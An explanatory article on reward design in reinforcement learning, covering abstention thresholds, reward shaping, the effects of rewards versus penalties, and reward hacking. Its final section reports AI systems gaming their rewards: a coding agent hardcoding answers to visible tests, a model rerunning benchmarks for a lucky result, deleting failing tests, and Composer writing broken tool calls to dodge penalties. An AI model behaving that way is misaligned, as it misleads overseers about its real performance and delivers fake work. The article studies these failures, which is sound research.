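The sizes of rewards matter most when an action may fail. Suppose an agent can act or do nothing. Acting brings a gain of G if it succeeds and a loss of L if it fails, while doing nothing brings 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for acting is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

p > L/(G + L)

Cursor, a code editor, uses this calculation in its Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion. The programmer presses Tab to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how to train a model to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. The formula gives a threshold of 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 for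 a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance.

Each decision brings exactly one reward, so adding the same constant to all three possible rewards doesn't change which choice is best. If the constant is 0.25, the rewards become 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection and 0.25 for showing nothing. None of them is negative, but the threshold is still 25%. A rejection still acts as a penalty, because the model would have received 0.25 by showing nothing.

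The usual alternative is to filter the model's output without changing the model. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter in GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, that scored each suggestion with a separate small model and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor's developers wanted the Tab model to stop producing bad suggestions, so they trained it with a policy gradient on users' reactions. This requires on-policy data, so they release new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

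The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If programmers typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Almost all of the suggestions that disappeared would have been rejected. Unlike the example, the reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

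Designers can set such a threshold badly without noticing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying still under published reward functions for self-driving cars. For example, with a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 1,000 per crash, driving scores higher for any car that averages more than 1,000 kilometres between crashes. Even under the most cautious of these functions, driving scored higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

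A much larger crash penalty would correct the threshold but could make learning harder. A beginner policy crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty its best option is to stay parked, which gives it no practice. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the driving improves.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A language model faces a similar choice when it can answer a question or say "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a wild guess is better than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule for tests that removes this incentive. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence threshold. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. A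 wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%.

Telling a model about such a penalty affects its behavior much less than you would expect from the arithmetic. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a test called RiskEval, in which models declined to answer about equally often regardless of the penalty stated in the prompt. Training with the penalty can have a much larger effect.

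In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct. They trained with GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the average for its group, so the effect of the 0 depends on the other replies. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average is −0.5, and training makes "I don't know" more likely. If the other reply is correct, the average is +0.5, and the 0 acts as a penalty, making "I don't know" less likely. For comparison, they also trained models with a two-level reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and "I don't know".

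The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents provided to the model. The last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

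Compared with the two-level reward, TruthRL lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. It is the better choice unless a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but varied the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is A, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + A)/2. They trained two small models, Granite with 2 billion weights and Qwen with 4 billion, on medical exam questions with four possible answers.

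| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite: "I don't know" | Granite: correct | Qwen: "I don't know" | Qwen: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

At −0.5 the threshold is 25%, the chance of guessing right among four answers, so there is never a reason to abstain. Granite's accuracy before training, 46.8%, plausibly explains its sudden change between −0.25 and 0. A model that cannot distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong does best to answer everything while the threshold is below its average accuracy, and nothing once the threshold is above it. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and changed more gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences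 of a few points mean little.

The same rewards failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite almost never produced the answer "I don't know", so there were hardly any such answers to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25 for that answer, it never produced it. Jha and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to make the phrase more common before starting reinforcement learning. With a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of problems. It got 26% wrong, compared with 34% without the extra stage, but solved only 35%, compared with 66%.

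A model can also learn to abstain too readily. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that training with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 often made models abstain more and more while their accuracy fell. Early in training, many groups of replies contain wrong answers and "I don't know" but no correct answer. In these groups, "I don't know" always has a positive advantage, so the model starts giving that reply to other questions, including some it could have learned to answer. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

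Instead of using a fixed reward, the researchers gave "I don't know" −1 if at least one reply in the group was correct and +1 if none was. They also began with a stage in which wrong answers and "I don't know" both got 0 on part of the data, so groups there without a correct answer had no effect on training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B gave 34.9% correct and 11.5% wrong answers when trained with the fixed rewards, and 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong with the new method. The new method scores higher even by the standard of the fixed rewards, which is correct minus wrong answers (26.0 against 23.4). Fixed rewards don't always lead to the trap, though. In Wei and colleagues' own experiments, the same model trained with the same fixed rewards answered 43.8% of Natural Questions correctly and 30.9% wrongly.

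Changing the size of the penalty for a wrong answer may have little effect under GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can erase the size of the penalty. Take a group with one wrong answer and one abstention ("I don't know"). If the penalty is 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the penalty is 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, but the advantages are the same. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare in the paper's training runs.

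This explains why an earlier attempt to train one model to follow many thresholds failed. He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, to stop the largest penalties from dominating the updates. For instance, multiplying all three rewards by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This scaling leaves the threshold at t, and when t is 25% it gives Cursor's rewards of 0.75 and −0.25.

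With these changes, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights responded to the accuracy target in its prompt. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

A filter may work better than training the model to abstain, at least when training is limited. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards of the same form as Cursor's on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on 504 questions brought no consistent improvement. A separate filter, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, worked better. On the trivia set TriviaQA, it let through answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own confidence let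 through answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, however, the trained filter scored worse than a system that always says "I don't know".

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

When success is rare, designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. A careless bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal.

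Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with numbers that also suit the corridor. The robot loses 1 point for each move and gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. It therefore gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 point every time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching a goal worth 100. If each step back also takes away 3 points, the robot loses 2 points per round trip instead.

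Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards in an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

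[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whichever route the agent took. In a task that never ends, the first term approaches 0 as n grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes the return of all policies that start from the same state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. It also subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, which leaves the best action unchanged.

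Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. To use a different kind of bonus safely, a designer has to know more about the task.

The theorem also explains the robot's jump into the pit. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). If c is −2 and γ is 0.9, that potential is 20. The final state must still have a potential of 0, so the amount added to the last reward should be 0 − 20 = −20 instead of −2. This −20 equals the discounted sum of a −2 at every step forever. Adding only −2 to the last reward lets an agent avoid all the later penalties by ending the episode early.

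This last step is easy to implement incorrectly. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the original proof covers only tasks that never end or that have a single final state. If episodes can end in several states with different potentials, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on what the agent did and can change the best policy. According to Müller and Kudenko, the potential must also be 0 when a training program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

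Shaping that preserves the best policy does not necessarily help the agent find it sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at the potentials. The bonus therefore works as a first guess about the value of each state. Even a perfect guess can fail if the agent's other starting values are badly off. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of every square in a 25-by-25 grid as its potential. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

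*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up a humanoid robot's learning only slightly compared with ordinary bonuses. Their main advantage was that the results depended much less on the size of the bonus.

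## Rewarding successes and penalising failures

A reward and a penalty of the same size have asymmetric effects. A reward makes one action more likely and all the others less likely. A penalty makes one action less likely but carries no information about what to do instead, so the policy's existing probabilities determine what replaces it.

### One update with three actions

A language model first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible token. The *softmax* function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides the results by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a policy has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and it draws the second. With a step size of 1 and an advantage of A, REINFORCE changes the logits as follows:

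change for the action drawn = A × (1 − its probability)

change for any other action = −A × its probability

An advantage of +1 changes the three logits by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. An advantage of −1 changes them by +0.5, −0.7 and +0.2.

| | First action | Second action (drawn) | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After an advantage of +1 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
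| After an advantage of −1 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The reward and the penalty change the logits by equal and opposite amounts, but their effects on the policy are not opposite. The reward makes the second action the most likely. The penalty lowers that action's probability by about 0.18, and nearly all of that goes to the first action, which was already the most likely, so the penalty hardly helps if the third action was the right one. If the first and third actions had shared the gain in proportion to their probabilities, they would have ended at 0.63 and 0.25. The first action gains more than its proportional share because, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves, a penalty raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability.

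The imbalance grows when the penalised action was already unlikely, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the *squeezing effect*. Suppose an agent has three actions with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Penalising the third lowers its probability to 0.2%, but also lowers the second to about 4% and raises the first to almost 96%. Penalising the first instead lowers it to 88% and raises the second to about 11%. Penalties can therefore narrow or broaden a policy, depending on how likely the penalised actions were.

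### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects by training models on only one kind of answer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, and the more general Qwen3-4B, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model wrote eight answers to every training problem, and a program checked them. One version of the training updated the policy using only the correct answers, each with a reward of +1, and another used only the wrong answers, each with a reward of −1.

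The researchers measured the results with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To reduce the effect of luck, they collected n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k answers contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k of all n answers)

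If two of eight answers are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. A model that always repeats the same answer gains nothing from extra attempts, so pass@k with a large k is sensitive to a loss of diversity in the answers.

The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems. The last row is for a reweighted method that Zhu and colleagues developed after seeing the other results.

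| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 96.3 |
| Both, with successes weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 87.1 | 96.7 |

Training on failures alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points. Training on successes alone raised it by 10.9 points, but the model then did worse than the untrained one when both had four or more attempts at each problem. With 256 attempts, the model trained on successes left 8.8% of the problems unsolved, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model.

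The pattern was similar on AIME 2025, a harder competition. Pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 53.3% when training only penalised failures, and fell to 43.3% when it only rewarded successes. AIME has just 30 problems, so these changes are a gain of two problems and a loss of one.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly when they trained the model on successes, but stayed close to the untrained model's level when they trained it on failures.

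### Why penalties alone can work

To explain these results, Zhu and colleagues calculated how a penalty changes the logits. If the model drew a wrong token y, the changes are proportional to

−π(y) × (1 − π(y)) for the wrong token

+π(y) × π(v) for any other token v

These are the changes from the three-action example multiplied by π(y), the probability of the wrong token. The factor appears because their loss uses the probability, whereas REINFORCE uses the logarithm of the probability. With this factor, the penalty in the example would move the policy only to 0.56, 0.23 and 0.20.

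Zhu and colleagues argue that such penalties preserve most of what a model has already learned. When the model is almost certain of a token, 1 − π(y) is close to zero, so the ordinary grammar in a wrong answer receives hardly any penalty. Penalising a wrong token shifts its probability mainly to alternatives that were already relatively likely. Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for it stop too. A bonus for high entropy, by contrast, also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense.

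Their training runs used a slightly different loss from the one they analysed. Like PPO's, this loss uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and the gradient of that ratio starts out equal to the gradient of the token's log-probability. The protective factor π(y) therefore disappears, and rare tokens receive full-size penalties, which squeeze the alternatives most.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of formula. It argues that penalties speed up the loss of diversity because the most likely alternative gains most. *SPS* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole answers that were unlikely to begin with.

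An experiment in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) largely reconciles the two views. Larger penalties on the most likely tokens in wrong answers raised entropy, while larger penalties on the least likely tokens lowered it. A model trained on its own answers mostly samples likely tokens, which may be why answers stayed diverse in Zhu and colleagues' runs.

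Training on successes and training on failures should have the same effect on average. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. The difference seen in practice must come from individual updates, which use a limited sample of answers, take steps of finite size and reuse each batch several times.

*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found such a difference between baselines that produce equally noisy updates. With a low baseline, most actions the agent tries have a positive advantage, so it tends to repeat them, which the paper calls *committal* behaviour. With a high baseline, most have a negative advantage, so it keeps switching to others. Training only on successes resembles using a low baseline, and training only on failures resembles using a high one. For one type of policy gradient, the paper proves that the baseline that makes updates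 least noisy can leave the agent stuck with an inferior policy, while certain higher baselines guarantee that it reaches the best one.

Weighted-REINFORCE trains on both correct and incorrect answers but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. On AIME it reached a pass@256 of 56.7%. It also kept working in long runs, whereas training on failures alone began to make the model worse after hundreds of updates.

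### What the model must already know

Penalties can only help if good alternatives are already fairly likely, as the results for Qwen3-4B illustrate. This model can reason at length before it answers or answer directly. In its reasoning mode, it solved 94.5% of the MATH problems on the first attempt before any further training. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode switched off. Training on failures brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, so both brought out an ability the model already had. Training on successes brought no improvement, because it reinforced the weaker style of answer the model was then giving.

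Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two other models, and concluded that Zhu and colleagues' finding holds only for some models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on failures roughly matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains on both successes and failures, when the model had 32 attempts. A second model had already learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and training on either successes or failures alone made it less accurate. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further tuning, training on successes initially taught the model to guess answers without working them out. Training on failures brought no steady improvement, and the model ended up producing garbled characters.

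When Tang and colleagues varied the weights given to successes and failures for the mathematics model, the ratio between the weights mattered more than their size. Doubling the weight of successes had much the same effect as halving the weight of failures. The best result came from giving successes half the weight of failures, a much milder imbalance than the 1 to 10 ratio in Weighted-REINFORCE.

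The choice of model also mattered in experiments by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who ran GRPO with the advantages of correct answers cut to a tenth of their usual size (*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*). On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this beat ordinary GRPO and kept pass@256 level with the untrained model. On Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, it again preserved pass@256 better than the alternatives did, but every form of training left pass@256 lower than in the untrained model.

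### Near misses and obvious errors

A model usually learns more from a plausible wrong answer than from an absurd one. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of the language model Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. They then scored each option in a multiple-choice test by how much more probable it was under the first copy than under the second.

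The original model got 60.0% of the questions right, and the copy trained on correct answers got 66.3%. Using both copies raised the score to 81.2%. The steepest gain, nearly 15 points, came from going from 64 wrong answers to 128, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than 1 point on average. Plausible errors worked best, such as answering "salt water" when asked which substance is a compound. Even unrelated phrases such as "is playing the piano" raised the score to about 70%.

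Hamdan and Yuret argue that the knowledge must already have been in the model, because a few hundred wrong answers cannot supply missing facts. Their method is not reinforcement learning, and the pair of model copies can't easily write text. The copy trained on wrong answers may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which would raise the score without any knowledge of science.

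Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested the idea on models that write full solutions. They first trained a separate model with a reversed reward, which was highest for clear, convincing reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In one example, their reward model scored such a solution at 3.34, slightly above a correct solution at 3.21, while an ordinary wrong one scored −3.13. They then paired the convincing errors with correct solutions and used the pairs to train other models with DPO, which learns directly from preferred and rejected answers. This raised the average score on seven tests by 2.03% for a Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Training on pairs with ordinary wrong answers did not consistently give better results than reinforcement learning alone.

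Penalising poorly chosen wrong answers can make a model less accurate. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used DPO on medical exam questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, accuracy was 14 points lower for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and 8 points lower for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. It was 7 points higher for a small Llama model, which had the weakest prior knowledge of the three. A model learns little from a random wrong option that it already gives a low probability, and penalising such unlikely text lowers the probability of alternatives more than penalising likely text does.

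### When the checker misses errors

Penalties are also useful when a checker can prove an answer wrong but not right. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still have one. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance on programming, logic and mathematics problems. With software tests and logic checks, every rejected answer was wrong. Depending on the task, 20% to 78% of the accepted answers were also wrong, so rewarding them would reinforce many mistakes.

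Their method, NOPO, therefore penalises rejected answers and never rewards accepted ones. The penalty fades once an answer becomes less likely than it was under the starting model. It also depends on how many answers to the same problem the checker accepted. If the checker accepted 4 of 16, the penalty is a quarter of its full strength, and if it accepted none, the penalty is zero.

To see why the last rule holds, suppose all three actions in the example are wrong. The policy draws the first action half the time, and its logit then falls by 0.5. The other half of the time, its logit rises by 0.5. These changes cancel on average, as do those for the other two actions, so the penalties only move the policy about at random.

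Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and measured its real accuracy with more complete tests.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

The best method depends on how the developer will use the model. If the user receives a single answer, GRPO scores more than 10 points higher than NOPO, even though GRPO rewarded some wrong programs. If the developer can generate hundreds of programs and test them all, NOPO solves far more problems. NOPO also did better on three other sets of programming problems, where its average pass@16 was 29.5%, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model.

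NOPO has less to learn from when the checker rarely finds a mistake. On a set of olympiad problems, the model checked its own answers and flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. GRPO did better than NOPO only on this task, and only with the larger of the two models.

### Entropy and the loss of diversity

Entropy, which developers often watch for signs that a model is losing diversity, is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen model with six algorithms. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the larger model's most likely answer was still correct on 71.0% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 71.8% with GRPO. The damage showed only over repeated attempts, where the GTPO model solved 89.6% of problems at least once in 64 tries (pass@64), compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% before training.

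Entropy can fall because a model has stopped making certain errors, because it has settled on one wording for a solution, or because it has lost a different correct solution. Only the last reduces the range of problems it can solve. Yu, Li and Wu found that wrong answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, so some of the fall in entropy during training is harmless.

They also grouped correct solutions by strategy. The effective number of strategies fell in every trained model they could assess, to between 84% and just under 100% of its original value. Models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64. The study covers one family of models with a single run per setting, so the link is tentative.

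Artificially raising entropy did not reproduce the benefit of penalties. Yu, Chen and colleagues added an entropy bonus to GRPO and adjusted it until the model's entropy matched that of the version with weakened rewards for success. This model solved fewer problems than ordinary GRPO at every number of attempts, and it often repeated itself.

### When penalties dominate

In ordinary GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so an answer the model did not write receives no consistent push up or down. Giving successes less weight makes the total negative. Yu, Chen and colleagues show that every possible answer's logit then receives an extra upward push in proportion to its probability. This helps the model find correct answers it has not yet tried, but it also helps wrong answers that are already likely.

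Suppose a group has four correct answers with advantages of +1 and four wrong answers with advantages of −1. Cutting the positive advantages to 0.1 makes the total −3.6. A wrong answer with a probability of 30% then receives −1 as its own penalty and 3.6 × 0.3 = +1.08 from the negative total, so its logit rises slightly. This assumes that the answer occurs only once in the group. An answer this likely would usually occur two or three times and be penalised each time, so the effect should be rarer than the formula suggests.

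Training with weakened rewards for success was still unstable. Of two runs with identical settings, one trained normally and the other collapsed after about 78 steps, when the number of problems the model failed on every attempt rose above 110.

Penalties can also damage a model's language. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studied agents that search for information over several rounds before answering. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training, and the agents gradually stopped producing coherent text. A failed search contains many well-formed sentences and probably some correct steps, and all of them receive the same penalty. Zhu and colleagues are right that a single penalty barely affects a token the model is sure of, but over many updates these small effects can add up if there are too few successes to reverse them.

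Tasks without a definite right answer need training on successes for another reason. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended medical questions, counting an answer as a success if it scored at least the average for its group. On one of their two test sets, another language model rated reasoning quality at 0.78 out of 1 after training on successes and 0.54 after training on failures. Training on failures did better on relevance and on similarity to a reference answer. On the other test set, the quality ratings were closer, at 0.74 and 0.70.

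Zeng and colleagues got the best relevance and similarity scores by weighting failures about five times as heavily as successes. When they weighted failures twenty times as heavily, both scores were lower than when they left successes out. This uneven pattern suggests that chance may have influenced which ratio scored best.

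## Scoring well without doing the task

A trained agent can earn a high reward and still fail at what its designers wanted. A well-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the track, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

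Circling scored well because the targets came back. If a full course had 40 targets of equal value, a boat circling three of them would have more points after 14 circles than a boat that hit all 40 once, and it could keep going. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, the same fault that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle in circles. The learning algorithm worked correctly in both cases, since it found a policy with a high return.

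### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Anthropic also uses the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of a model's training but not its spirit. An exact definition needs two rewards. The *proxy* reward is the one training uses, and the *true* reward is one that would measure what the designers want, which they usually can't write down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

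J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. A change from π to π′ then raises the reward in training while making the agent worse at its real task.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

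The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, it earns 0.5 on average from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 but is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Almost any practical reward is therefore hackable, though the proof doesn't show whether a particular agent will find the hack.

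*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test for that. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. Hacking has occurred if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. The boat's policy counts as hacking if human play is the base. But the test can miss hacks in a policy that has improved overall. For example, a coding model that goes from solving 50% of its tasks to solving 60% and faking another 20% has a higher true return, as long as the fakes do little harm. Researchers therefore usually judge each of a coding agent's attempts separately.

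A hack is different from an ordinary mistake that the checker overlooks. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how coding agents' programs do on tests the agents can see and on hidden tests. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, wrote a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. Each part passed its own visible tests, but the program failed on hidden queries that combined them. Both programs scored better on the visible tests than they deserved, but the database program was a real, if poor, attempt at the task, so a gap between visible and hidden test scores does not by itself prove hacking.

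A shortcut is not a hack if the designers would accept it. If the corridor robot finds a shorter route to its dock through a door the designer had forgotten, it has still done its job. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a less acceptable shortcut. The model measured the same code repeatedly, without improving it, until it got a good result, and wrote in its notes "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low".

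*Reward tampering* is a form of hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. A coding agent that deletes the tests it is failing is tampering, but the boat was not, because the game counted its points correctly. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour.

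### How Composer learned to avoid penalties

Cursor, whose Tab model learned when to show a suggestion, also trains a coding agent called Composer on users' reactions. Composer edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version to users, collects billions of tokens from their sessions and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy.

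To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a *tool call*, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't bring a negative reward.

An invented example shows how this can happen even though broken calls never earn a reward. Suppose that on one type of hard task, Composer writes a valid call 95% of the time and a broken one 5% of the time. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and the baseline is the average reward over all tasks, 0.7. If valid calls lead to success on only 20% of these hard tasks, their average advantage is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. Training then makes valid calls less likely, which makes broken calls more likely. With the REINFORCE rule and a step size of 1, one update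 raises the probability of a broken call from 5% to 5.2%. At 50%, the same update raises it to 62%. Because the broken calls are missing from the data, nothing pushes their probability back down.

On easy tasks, valid calls lead to success 90% of the time and have an average advantage of +0.2, so training makes broken calls rarer. The model therefore learns to break its calls only on tasks where it is likely to fail.

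Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the invented example, a broken call would then have a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.7. A real attempt has a higher advantage, −0.5, so training would favour it.

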